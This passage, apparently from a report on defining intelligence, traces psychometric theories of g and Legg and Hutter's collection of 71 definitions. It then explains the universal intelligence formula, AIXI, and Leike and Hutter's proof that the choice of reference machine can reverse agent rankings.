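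The American Psychological Association also responded to *The Bell Curve*, setting up a task force of eleven psychologists with a broad range of opinions, including Sternberg. Their unanimous report (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1995, in *Intelligence*) appeared in the association's journal in 1996. It acknowledged that no concept of intelligence "commands universal assent" and cited the two dozen definitions of 1986 as evidence. Neisser and colleagues saw no cause for dismay in this, because scientists seldom start from definitions that everyone accepts, though their work may produce some in time.

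That is a fair answer to anyone who demands a definition before research starts, but by 1996 psychologists had been measuring intelligence for more than ninety years. In the 2016 exchange, Richard Haier, who studies intelligence with brain scans, similarly defended the field by saying that psychologists had agreed on the definition well enough to make progress for over a century, and that scientists had also changed their definitions of "atom" and "gene" dramatically as they learned more.

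Discoveries about test scores have not forced psychologists to give up any definition of intelligence, the way finding smaller particles inside atoms led physicists to stop defining atoms as indivisible. Haier and colleagues still offered three different definitions in 2016. Haier described a set of mental abilities that includes a general ability to solve problems. Sternberg's definition involved learning from experience and adapting to environments, as many definitions had in 1921.

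The task force found considerable agreement about the tests. Critics of testing did not dispute that scores are stable and predict school achievement rather well. They objected that a concept of intelligence based on test scores alone leaves out important abilities.

Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences includes musical ability and skilled use of the body. Neisser and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet conclusively shown that tests of these abilities were stable and valid, and that it was debatable whether bodily skill is an intelligence or a special talent. Researchers can answer the first point by developing better tests, but further testing will not settle the second, which is about what to call the skill.

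Sternberg divided intelligence into analytic, creative and practical parts, and argued that standard tests mainly measure the analytic part. Several studies support a distinction between academic and practical ability. Brazilian street children who had failed mathematics at school could do the sums they needed for their street businesses. Skilled bettors on harness races used a mental model with as many as seven interacting variables, and how well they did this was unrelated to their intelligence test scores. These studies show that people can reason well about a familiar subject without doing well on tests, but not that there is a general practical intelligence, because a good bettor may not be equally good at running a business.

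### Abilities in a hierarchy

While psychologists disagreed about the definition, they made good progress in mapping how test scores correlate. Spearman had stressed one general factor. Thurstone later found about a dozen "primary mental abilities", seven of which turned up repeatedly, including verbal comprehension, spatial visualization and associative memory. These abilities correlate with one another, and a more general factor can account for those correlations, so the two approaches are less opposed than they once seemed.

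For example, suppose two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.70, two tests of picturing shapes also correlate at 0.70, and each vocabulary test correlates with each shape test at 0.35. The higher correlations within each pair suggest separate verbal and spatial factors. Applying Spearman's correction for measurement error to the pairs gives a correlation between the two factors of 0.35 divided by the square root of 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.50. A researcher with several such factors can analyze their correlations in the same way as those between tests, and look for a broader factor behind them.

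In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll reported a reanalysis of several hundred sets of test data that other researchers had collected. He arranged the results in three levels. Narrow abilities, such as memory span, are at the bottom. These group into a small number of broad abilities, and g is at the top.

Carroll's results fitted well with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. Cattell had separated fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized ability, which depends on learned knowledge and skills. Horn had added other broad abilities, such as visual processing. Psychologists later combined the three men's work into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. It guides the design of many modern tests, and AI researchers have since used it to score AI systems. Carroll believed in a general factor but Horn did not, so people who use the model still disagree about its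 top level.

This is a real case of convergence, similar to what happened with probability. Psychologists gave separate names to abilities they had once treated as competing accounts of intelligence, and could then study each one without agreeing on what intelligence is.

The map depends on some choices. If a researcher requires all the factors to be uncorrelated, no general factor can appear above them. Jensen considered this method wrong for abilities because it hides something in the data. He is right that the tests correlate positively whichever method a researcher chooses. The choice of tests is harder to justify. Nobody can draw a random sample from all possible mental tests, since most of them don't exist. Jensen replied that g comes out much the same from one varied set of existing tests to another. That is good evidence about the tests psychologists have made, but not about kinds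 of ability they have never tried to test.

Late in the decade, Jensen wrote in *The G Factor* that more research of the same kind was very unlikely to disconfirm g or to add anything essentially new.

Test scores also predicted school achievement, college grades, job performance and success in military training. Jensen reported that g accounts for most of this predictive power, and that the tests would be almost useless for these purposes without it. g predicts performance better in professional and managerial jobs than in unskilled ones. In music, art and literature, very few people below a certain level of g succeed, but above that level other qualities matter more.

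Sternberg and his collaborators found that knowledge people pick up on the job without formal teaching also predicts job performance fairly well and is largely independent of test scores. Jensen and others criticized this work. Both sides compared correlations with an outside result, as Thurstone had recommended in 1921. Neither needed a definition of intelligence, because the correlations would have been the same under Terman's definition or Colvin's.

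### Competing explanations of g

Psychologists who accept the hierarchy can still disagree about what g is. Neisser and colleagues listed four interpretations: a mere statistical regularity, a kind of mental energy, a general ability to reason abstractly, and a measure of how fast the nervous system processes information.

Jensen favored processing speed. He measured how quickly people responded in very simple tasks, such as pressing the right button when one of several lights came on. Almost everyone gets these tasks right when there is no time limit, but faster people still tended to have higher g. The correlation averaged about −0.35 for a single task (negative because a shorter time is better) and reached about −0.70 when he combined several tasks. Squaring −0.70 gives 0.49, so reaction times could account for about half of the variation in g.

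Speed might matter for difficult problems because people can hold information in mind for only a few seconds, and someone who processes it faster can combine more of it before any is lost. Jensen borrowed a formula from two German psychologists in which the capacity of this working memory equals processing speed multiplied by the time that information lasts. The psychologists estimated 15 bits per second and 5 to 6 seconds for an average adult, or about 80 bits. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

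The evidence from nerves themselves is weaker. Sternberg and Kaufman describe an experiment by Jensen and a colleague in which signal speed in the brain correlated with IQ at only about 0.1 to 0.2. Another team found correlations of about 0.4 between IQ and signal speed in the arm, but a later attempt to repeat the result failed. In *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, Sternberg (2022) judged that the search for basic processes had had "at best, mixed success". He pointed out that a moderate correlation does not show which way the causation runs. For example, people who reason well may be better at concentrating on a dull reaction-time task.

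Other psychologists doubt that g causes anything. In the mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary finds it easier to follow an argument, and a child who reasons well can guess the meanings of new words. Each ability also has its own limit, which depends on the child's genes and surroundings, and these limits may be unrelated.

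With only two abilities, the model's final levels are easy to calculate. Call the levels x₁ and x₂, the limits K₁ and K₂, and the strength of the help each ability gives the other c. Then:

- x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂
- x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁

Let c be 0.2. A child whose limits are both 100 ends up at 125 on both abilities. A child whose limits are 130 and 100 ends up at about 156 and 131. Both children have a limit of 100 on the second ability, but the second child finishes about 6 points higher on it because that child's stronger first ability raises it more. If the two limits are uncorrelated across many children and vary equally, the final levels correlate at 2c/(1 + c²), or about 0.38. With many abilities instead of two, a researcher would extract a general factor from the scores, although the model contains no general ability.

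In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway gave another explanation, process overlap theory, which develops Thomson's idea of shared influences. On their account, solving a problem requires both processes specific to its content, such as handling words or shapes, and executive processes, which direct attention and keep track of information. A verbal test and a spatial test use different specific processes but many of the same executive ones, so their scores correlate.

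Kovacs and Conway also argue that executive processes act as a bottleneck. Suppose a person has a 90% chance of handling the words in a verbal problem correctly, but only a 60% chance of keeping track of the steps. If both are necessary and independent, the chance of solving the problem is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. The same person would also have a 54% chance of solving a spatial problem with the same two probabilities, so weak executive processes lower both scores. On this theory, g summarizes the overlap between tests, and no single process has to be involved in all of them.

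These explanations are hard to tell apart using scores from a single testing session, because they all predict positive correlations, but they make different predictions about learning. If one underlying cause produces the correlations, teaching children more words should not improve their spatial ability unless it changes that cause. The mutualism model predicts that the teaching should help a little, perhaps only after years. Process overlap theory predicts that it should help if the lessons also improve the executive processes that both abilities use.

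Scores could predict grades equally well on all three accounts, but psychologists can say that a pupil did well at school *because of* her high g only if g is a cause. On the mutualism model, g only summarizes the abilities that helped her.

### Definitions in recent work

Researchers on intelligence now tend to mention the problem of definition and move on. Son and Hausman (2024) write in *A Special Issue Introduction* that intelligence is generally accepted to mean a person's cognitive abilities, and that they are "less interested in defining what intelligence is" than in what it gets people in life. For *The Nature of Human Intelligence*, Sternberg asked 19 of the field's most cited researchers the same questions about how they measure and investigate intelligence and how it develops. According to its description, the book contains many points of consensus and many different perspectives.

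New definitions still appear, as Chen's 2026 proposal shows. Davide Serpico, a philosopher of science, writes in a recent encyclopedia entry that few concepts in psychology are so widely used and so hard to define as intelligence. He writes that surveys of psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have collected dozens of definitions, though some elements recur, such as abstract reasoning and the ability to learn.

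## Legg and Hutter collect seventy definitions, 2007

AI researchers had their own reason to want a single definition of intelligence. An IQ score compares a person with other people. This kind of comparison makes little sense for machines, because one machine may outperform another many times over and new ones keep arriving. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter published 71 definitions they had gathered over the years while working on a measure of intelligence for any kind of system. As far as they knew, it was the largest such collection.

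Legg and Hutter thought it too pessimistic to say that intelligence "cannot be fully defined". They argued that many of the definitions mean the same thing when suitably interpreted, even though the wording differs. If they were right, the disagreement that psychologists had recorded in 1921 and 1986 was largely about wording, and one general definition could replace most of the others.

### What is on the list

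Eighteen of the definitions are "collective", meaning they come from reference works or groups of people. The *American Heritage Dictionary* defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", and the *World Book Encyclopedia* defines it as "the ability to adapt to the environment".

Another 35 come from psychologists. Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and J. P. Das as the ability to plan and structure one's behavior "with an end in view". Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, who wrote *The Bell Curve*, defined it as "cognitive ability".

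The last 18 come from AI researchers. Marvin Minsky defined intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems". Roger Schank wrote that it means "getting better over time", and Ray Kurzweil defined it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

The definitions are of very different kinds, so their number is weaker evidence of disagreement about intelligence than writers often suggest. Sixteen of the 18 collective definitions come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and similar works. Dictionary editors record how people use a word and do not normally offer a theory of what it refers to. They also borrow from one another, as Legg and Hutter pointed out. The *Compact Oxford English Dictionary* has "the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills", which is almost the same as the *American Heritage* entry. The two editors may have observed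 the same usage, or one may have drawn on the other's entry.

The two remaining collective entries are the statement that 52 researchers signed in 1994 and a sentence from the American Psychological Association's task force. The second is an odd choice because it lists ways individuals differ, such as how well they understand complex ideas, and comes from a report that said no concept of intelligence had won universal assent.

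Many of the psychologists' entries are also related. Eleven come from ten of the fourteen people who answered the *Journal of Educational Psychology* in 1921, with Thurstone appearing twice. Thorndike, whose answer the journal printed first, is missing. Legg and Hutter took nine of these definitions from a single handbook edited by Robert Sternberg.

Legg and Hutter began with Sternberg's remark that, "viewed narrowly", there seem to be almost as many definitions of intelligence as experts asked to define it. In *Applied Intelligence*, Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko make nearly the same remark about the fourteen answers of 1921, but add that, from another point of view, at least two themes, learning from experience and adapting to the environment, run through several of the answers. People now attach the remark to a list of 71 definitions, but it fits a group of fourteen, and Sternberg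 himself considered it incomplete.

Some entries do not compete with the others. In his, Hans Eysenck describes three meanings of "intelligence", which he calls Intelligence A, B and C, without choosing between them. Arthur Jensen is quoted as defining it as "a general factor that runs through all types of performance", though by 1994 he wanted scientists to stop using the word. One of the AI definitions is Legg and Hutter's own.

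Without the sixteen reference works and Legg and Hutter's own entry, 54 definitions remain, but they are not 54 rival theories. Most of the people on the list wrote a sentence or two to say what they were studying. Spearman and Thomson, who did have rival theories of why test scores correlate, are not on it. The list is good evidence that no standard wording exists, but much weaker evidence of how many incompatible views people hold.

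### From the list to one sentence

Legg and Hutter found three features that occur often in the definitions: intelligence belongs to an individual agent dealing with an environment, it has to do with how well the agent succeeds at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into a one-sentence definition: intelligence measures how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

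Legg and Hutter did not say how many entries had each feature, or give a rule for deciding whether an entry had it, so a second reader with the same list cannot check the result. They admitted that nobody can show objectively that one definition is the correct one, and defended theirs as more concise, precise and general than most.

The sentence was also older than the published list. Legg and Hutter had already derived it, word for word, from six definitions of human intelligence in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006). They derived it again in *Universal Intelligence* (December 2007), this time from ten definitions. They had picked those ten for taking "a similar perspective", so it is not surprising that they found common features. Their work on measuring intelligence had also started from Hutter's earlier mathematical theory of an ideal agent, which already contained agents,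 environments and rewards. The sentence may still be a good definition, but its fit with the list is weaker evidence for it than a fit with definitions chosen by somebody else would be.

Part of Legg and Hutter's derivation depends on the word "profit" in Walter Dearborn's 1921 definition of intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". They took the idea of success or "profit" to imply that the agent has a goal. Dearborn probably meant only that an intelligent person learns from what happens, and most of the other nine definitions do not mention goals either.

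*Universal Intelligence* also discussed definitions that seemed not to fit its own. The 52 signatories had mentioned reasoning, planning and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter replied that an agent without these abilities would succeed in fewer environments, so their definition includes them implicitly. They regarded intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and did not try to specify which ones an agent needs, because that would be very difficult and would depend on the tasks. Some of the abilities might be ones that humans lack. Not specifying them is an advantage if the aim is to compare a person with a robot. Legg and Hutter were more critical of Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking", which they said only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. V. A. C. Henmon had included "knowledge possessed", and they asked whether that would make a library intelligent.

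### Counting the features

The count below, made for this report, gives a rough check on Legg and Hutter's synthesis. It classifies each entry by its wording, and an entry can count under several features.

| Feature | What an entry has to mention | Collective (18) | Psychologists (35) | AI researchers (18) | All (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | an environment, a situation, circumstances or the world | 6 | 11 | 11 | 28 |
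| Learning | learning, acquiring something, being educable, profiting from experience or getting better | 15 | 7 | 4 | 26 |
| Goals | a goal, objective, end, purpose or success | 0 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Limited resources | limits on time, speed, computation or other resources | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Culture | culture | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Counting words is a crude method because it misses definitions that describe learning in other terms. Jean Piaget, for example, described a mind that keeps changing its ideas to fit new experience but used none of the listed words for learning. The count also leaves out entries that mention only adapting or adjusting to circumstances. Including those under learning would raise the total from 26 to 35, about half the list. Another reader might classify a few entries differently, but not enough to change the main pattern.

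Goals appear mostly in the AI researchers' definitions and in none of the collective ones. Only 12 of the 71 entries mention both a goal and an environment, and nine of those come from AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter. Their sentence is therefore a fair summary of how AI researchers defined intelligence, but less faithful to the definitions from dictionaries and psychologists, which mention learning more often than anything else in the table.

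Legg and Hutter's list of three features still included learning, since the third was the ability to adapt to different goals and environments. Their final definition keeps only "a wide range of environments" from that feature. An agent could do well in a wide range of environments because it adapts to each one, or because its designers prepared it for all of them in advance.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) summarized the same list differently in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. In their reading, the definitions share the idea that intelligence belongs to agents in an environment and concerns the ability to adapt to novel situations, but they did not include goals in this common core. They then drew up ten criteria from the list and other literature, and asked 303 researchers, mostly academics, which ones were relevant to their own use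 of the word "intelligence".

Adaptability was relevant for 83% of respondents and acquiring knowledge for 79%, compared with 55% for achieving goals and 45% for interacting with an environment. The survey's wording may have lowered the figure for goals, because it described achieving them partly as "optimizing for specific tasks", which sounds narrow. Højer and colleagues found few differences between fields in the criteria people chose, which supports Legg and Hutter's belief that people broadly agree on what intelligence involves. But people who agree on that can still disagree about which of two systems is more intelligent.

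Legg and Hutter deliberately left limited resources out of their definition, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if every real agent has limited time and computing power, a definition doesn't need to say so. And if somebody found a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be strange to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also imagined a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human, and thought nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

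The rat is a good argument against dividing performance by brain size, but not everyone who includes resource limits proposes that. Pei Wang, whose definition is on the list, described intelligence as adapting to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". On that view, a machine with a prepared answer for every situation would not need intelligence, whereas Legg and Hutter would count it as highly intelligent, however large its table of answers. Chen cites a 2018 survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis in which 56% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with Wang's definition, more than with any of the other eight. Resource limits also continue to appear in new definitions. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" to build and use internal structure that improves prediction, control and robustness.

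Culture appears in only three entries, all from psychologists. Anne Anastasi's definition refers to survival and advancement in a particular culture. Legg and Hutter dealt with this by observing that culture is part of an agent's environment, which is true but changes what the definition measures. Someone who is very successful in one culture and helpless in every other would be highly intelligent in the first by Anastasi's definition, but would do badly on an average over a wide range of environments.

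### Two agents and 200 tasks

An example can show whether the definitions mean the same thing. Suppose two agents attempt the same 200 tasks, with the same number of trials at each. Agent A can do 100 of the tasks from the start and never learns the rest. Agent B can do none of the 200 at first, but masters any task after failing it ten times. An agent's score is the share of its trials that succeed.

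A scores 0.50 however many trials there are. B fails the first ten trials at every task and succeeds from then on, so with *n* trials per task, where *n* is at least 10, it scores (*n* − 10)/*n*. B therefore scores lower than A with 15 trials (5/15, or 0.33), the same with 20, and higher with 40 (30/40, or 0.75).

B is more intelligent than A under several definitions on the list, regardless of the number of trials. Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" is the clearest case, because B can acquire 200 abilities and A can acquire none. Dearborn's capacity to learn and Schank's "getting better over time" give the same result.

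Other definitions favor A. Boring's appears on the list as "what is measured by intelligence tests", and most standard tests consist of one-off problems. Legg and Hutter call such tests static, as opposed to dynamic tests, where a tester gives feedback after each attempt and watches how the person improves. On a static test of these 200 tasks, A would get half of them right and B none. The psychologist W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as the ability "to solve new problems", which also favors A if a problem counts as new only the first time an agent meets it.

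Other definitions give no fixed answer. The computer scientist Hassan Masum and his colleagues defined intelligence as "doing well at a broad range of tasks", and whether A or B does better depends on how long they have. The answer under Legg and Hutter's own definition also depends on the time allowed. Minsky's definition gives no ranking until someone says which tasks are hard.

The definitions are therefore not all equivalent, and Woodrow's cannot be reconciled with Boring's on this point without changing what one of them meant. Many of the dictionary entries and some of the AI researchers' definitions do mean the same thing, but definitions that emphasize learning differ from those that emphasize present ability.

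Legg and Hutter called this difference "a fundamental point of divergence" when discussing Woodrow, and asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly, but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. They thought the disagreement was about time. They wrote that solving a difficult problem immediately depends on experience, while solving it after a very long time may only require trying every possibility. They concluded that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt and learn "as quickly as possible" within the constraints of the problem.

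By that standard B is more intelligent, because A's 100 ready-made solutions count as experience. But with 15 trials per task, A is better at achieving goals, which is how the definition Legg and Hutter adopted measures intelligence. Their paper's two descriptions of intelligence can therefore rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

Legg and Hutter had an answer to the charge that they had left out learning. They wrote that learning and adapting are implicit in the definition, because these capacities enable an agent to succeed in a wide range of environments. The example partly supports this, since B reaches 0.75 only because it can learn. The answer is more convincing if the range is wide. If there are 2,000 tasks instead of 200, and A still knows how to do only 100 of them, A's score falls to 0.05, while B still scores 0.33 with 15 trials because it can learn any of the tasks. No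 agent can start with a solution to every problem in an unlimited range, so success over a wide enough range requires learning.

But B scores nothing in the first ten trials, however many tasks there are, so A stays ahead with its 0.05 if the trials end by then. Success reflects learning only when the agent has time to use what it has learned, a condition that Woodrow's definition doesn't include.

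One remedy would be to give the two abilities separate names, as Carnap did for probability. Cattell had already distinguished fluid from crystallized ability, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that his distinction captures "two distinct notions" of what intelligence means. That is hard to reconcile with their view that the definitions mostly differ in wording. In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023), Paul Rosenbloom, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, proposed a similar division for both machines and people. He calls the ability to choose the best action here and now "immediate intelligence", and that ability combined with learning over a lifetime "cumulative intelligence". He cites the 71 definitions and concludes that existing definitions "are not all concerned with the same thing".

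Measuring learning alone would not make the ranking simple. Chen treats adaptation to an environment and efficiency of learning as separate definitions, and raises two difficulties with defining intelligence as efficiency of learning. Children learn many things faster than adults, so by that definition people would become less intelligent as they grew up. And one student may learn the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slow down, while another starts slowly and is faster at the end, so which of them learns more efficiently depends on where the examiner stops measuring.

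Legg and Hutter gave a similar example with rewards. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has averaged close to 0.9 and the second only 0.36. After 1,000 rounds the second has overtaken the first, with an average of about 0.94. Legg and Hutter wrote that which agent is better depends on how we value reward in the near future against reward later on. They wanted a single definition without an adjustable setting for patience, so they had to settle in the formula how much early success counts and how much each environment counts. Their one-sentence definition had left both open.

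## The universal intelligence formula and its dependence on a choice of language, 2000–2015

To turn their one-sentence definition into a formula, Legg and Hutter weighted each environment by the length of its shortest description, which depends on the language used. They thought the choice of language would seldom matter much. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this choice can determine which agents count as intelligent.

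### Building the formula

In the formula, the agent and the environment interact in rounds, and each reward is between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter put no limits on the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing keys. The environment must be computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from what has happened so far. Environments can therefore include chance, as in one example where the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is correct.

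An agent's success in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect to collect. This total could grow forever if the number of rounds is unlimited. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards, for example by multiplying a reward by 0.95 for each round of delay. But an agent with that discount rate hardly plans more than 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks require planning further ahead. To avoid choosing a rate, Legg and Hutter allowed only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The balance between early and late success then depends on the environment.

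One of these environments is a playground slide. In round *k*, resting at the bottom earns a reward of 1/2^(*k*+4) and climbing earns nothing. After climbing, the agent slides down in the next round, and sliding in round *k* earns 1/2^*k*. An agent that always rests collects 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 and so on, for a total of 1/16. An agent that alternates between climbing and sliding collects 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, for a total of 1/3. To find the better strategy on purpose, an agent has to look at least two rounds ahead.

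There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter based the weights on Kolmogorov complexity (K). The K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have a low K, because a short program can print them. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have a very high K, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. Similarly, the K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. These programs have to run on a particular universal computer (one that can imitate any other), which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a programming language.

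An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment with a K of 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one with a K of 10 has a weight of about 1/1,000. The universal intelligence of an agent π is the weighted sum of its success in every environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and an agent that remembers more or looks further ahead scores higher still. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores lower than the simplest of these learners because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter thought a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for human senses. Someone who expects a measure of intelligence to put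 people far above a simple algorithm may see this as a reason to doubt the formula.

### AIXI and its forerunners

The formula is based on a theory of prediction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. His method considers every program that could have produced a sequence, discards those whose output doesn't match the sequence so far, and gives more weight to the shorter programs among the rest. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend this as a complete method of prediction because computable hypotheses cover "essentially any conceivable natural environment".

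In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined Solomonoff's predictor with decision theory to define an ideal agent that acts as well as predicts, now known as AIXI. AIXI begins by giving every computable environment the weight 2^(−K). After each round, it shifts weight toward the environments that predicted what just happened. It then finds the plan with the highest expected total reward under the current weights and takes the first step.

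No agent can score higher than AIXI on universal intelligence, but this is not independent evidence that the formula measures intelligence, because AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes the score. The score is the reward an agent can expect if its environment is drawn at random with probabilities proportional to 2^(−K). Hutter defined AIXI first, then used the same equations to order agents by intelligence, and the score came from that ordering. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), he wrote that proving the ordering reliable would prove AIXI universally optimal. He believed the ordering was reliable but had no proof.

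In 1998, before AIXI, the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published the C-test, a test for people based on similar ideas. The person continues or completes a series of letters. For example, the series a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because it alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. The test rates the difficulty of each item by a computable relative of K that also takes running time into account. The first series has a complexity of 12, while the series a, d, g, j has 9. Legg and Hutter saw their formula as extending the C-test to agents that act, much as AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor.

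### A change of language can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only three environments, X, Y and Z, and two agents have been tested in all of them. The table shows their total rewards and the complexity of each environment on two reference machines. The machines differ only in which of X and Y is easier to describe.

| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | K on machine 1 | K on machine 2 |
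|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 3 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.9 | 8 | 8 |

On machine 1, agent A is more intelligent:

- A: 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 + 0.2/256 ≈ 0.120
- B: 0.6/8 + 0.9/32 + 0.9/256 ≈ 0.107

On machine 2, agent B is more intelligent:

- A: 0.9/32 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/256 ≈ 0.054
- B: 0.6/32 + 0.9/8 + 0.9/256 ≈ 0.135

Neither agent has changed its behavior or earned a different reward in any environment.

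Real languages can differ far more than this. Suppose describing chess takes 1,000 bits in one language. The weight of chess is then 1/2^1000, and playing it well adds practically nothing to Deep Blue's score. But someone could design a language with a three-bit command that sets up a game of chess. In that language chess has a weight of 1/8, and Deep Blue would score higher than many agents that can learn.

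Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, and they still described universal intelligence as independent of "any subjective criteria".

### Why the invariance theorem does not prevent this

People who work with Kolmogorov complexity often treat the choice of machine as harmless because of the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other, so a program for machine 1 will also run on machine 2 with a translator in front of it. If the translator is *c* bits long, a string's K is at most *c* bits higher on machine 2 than on machine 1. A translator in the other direction gives a similar limit.

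If the translator is 1,000 bits long and a long string has a complexity of a billion bits, the choice of machine hardly affects the result. It hardly affects Solomonoff's method in the long run either. When the method predicts a deterministic computable sequence, the number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's K. Changing the machine raises this limit by a fixed amount, which matters less as the sequence gets longer.

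But an intelligence score has no long run over which the translator's effect can fade. Adding *c* bits to K divides an environment's weight by 2^*c*, and the simplest environments have the largest weights. In the example, complexities change by at most 2 bits, so an environment's weight and an agent's score can each rise or fall by up to a factor of 4. The theorem guarantees that two agents keep their order only if one scores more than 16 times as high as the other. With translators of 100 bits, which are very short programs, it would have to score more than 2^200 (about 10^60) times as high. Legg and Hutter wrote that K is "nearly independent" of the reference machine, which is true of K for complex things but not of 2^(−K).

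Gödel had admired computability because its definition does not depend on the language chosen. Universal intelligence keeps part of this advantage, since the set of computable environments is the same for every universal machine. But the weights given to those environments depend on program length, which depends on the language.

### Leike and Hutter's badly chosen machines

Leike and Hutter showed how much a bad choice of machine can distort the scores. In their simplest example, they take an AIXI built for an ordinary reference machine and define an environment that always gives zero reward if the agent's first action matches this AIXI's, and always gives the maximum reward otherwise. The environment is computable because its program only has to store one action. They then choose a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Under that machine, the same AIXI scores at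 most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

In that example the choice of machine distorts the test, but a bad choice can also make the agent itself behave badly. For any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the environment never gives any reward again. If a machine gives this environment 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture, an AIXI built with that machine will follow the policy unless the policy's expected reward is close to zero.

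AIXI never discovers that the threat is empty, even though it learns from experience, because while it follows the policy, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations. It would have to depart from the policy to find out. It estimates only about a 1% chance that departing is safe, so the expected value of departing is at most about 0.0099, even if a safe departure would earn the maximum reward. AIXI therefore stays with the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike describes the agent as conforming to a "dogmatic ideology" out of fear of going to hell.

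If the policy is terrible, an AIXI built this way scores close to the minimum on the ordinary scale. When an examiner uses the dogmatic machine to score agents, the policy it protects scores close to the maximum. Doing nothing can then count as almost the most intelligent behavior. The maximum on such a scale may not be very high, because no agent can score much higher than one that does nothing.

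For agents with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter also found a machine that makes all agents equally intelligent. Before the agent's actions reach the environment, the machine combines them with an unknown string of random bits, so on average no action is better than any other.

Hutter, who invented AIXI, had also proved that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property does not involve weights, so the choice of machine cannot affect it. But Leike and Hutter proved that every agent has this property, so it does not set AIXI apart. Whenever a rival does better than an agent in one environment, there is another environment that rewards the agent and punishes the rival from the point where they act differently. Leike and Hutter concluded that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that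 AIXI is a "relative theory".

### The search for a natural machine

These proofs show that bad machines exist, but not that the programming languages people use are bad. An obvious reply is to rule out contrived machines, which requires a way to recognize them.

The physicist Markus Müller looked for a natural machine, meaning one that other machines can imitate easily. He imagined moving randomly between machines, with a move more likely when the translator is shorter, and asked how often each machine would come up in the long run, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to allow only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine, but as Leike and Hutter point out, someone then has to choose the standard.

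Short translators would not give much protection anyway. The dogmatic machine in the example needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. The translator in the other direction has to describe the protected policy, but that takes few bits if the policy is simple, such as doing nothing.

Leike and Hutter blame the problem on AIXI's lack of exploration, which means it may never correct the bias in its initial weights. Tor Lattimore had designed an agent that explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. But it has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. More exploration also doesn't change the formula for scoring agents, which still needs a reference machine.

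Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still use universal intelligence as a formal definition of machine intelligence in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They acknowledge that the choice of machine may have practical effects "beyond a theoretical nuisance". They also mention the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds is not what matters for AI systems that have to be useful in ours. Leaving out some worlds would require further strong assumptions.

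### Computing the score and paying for computation

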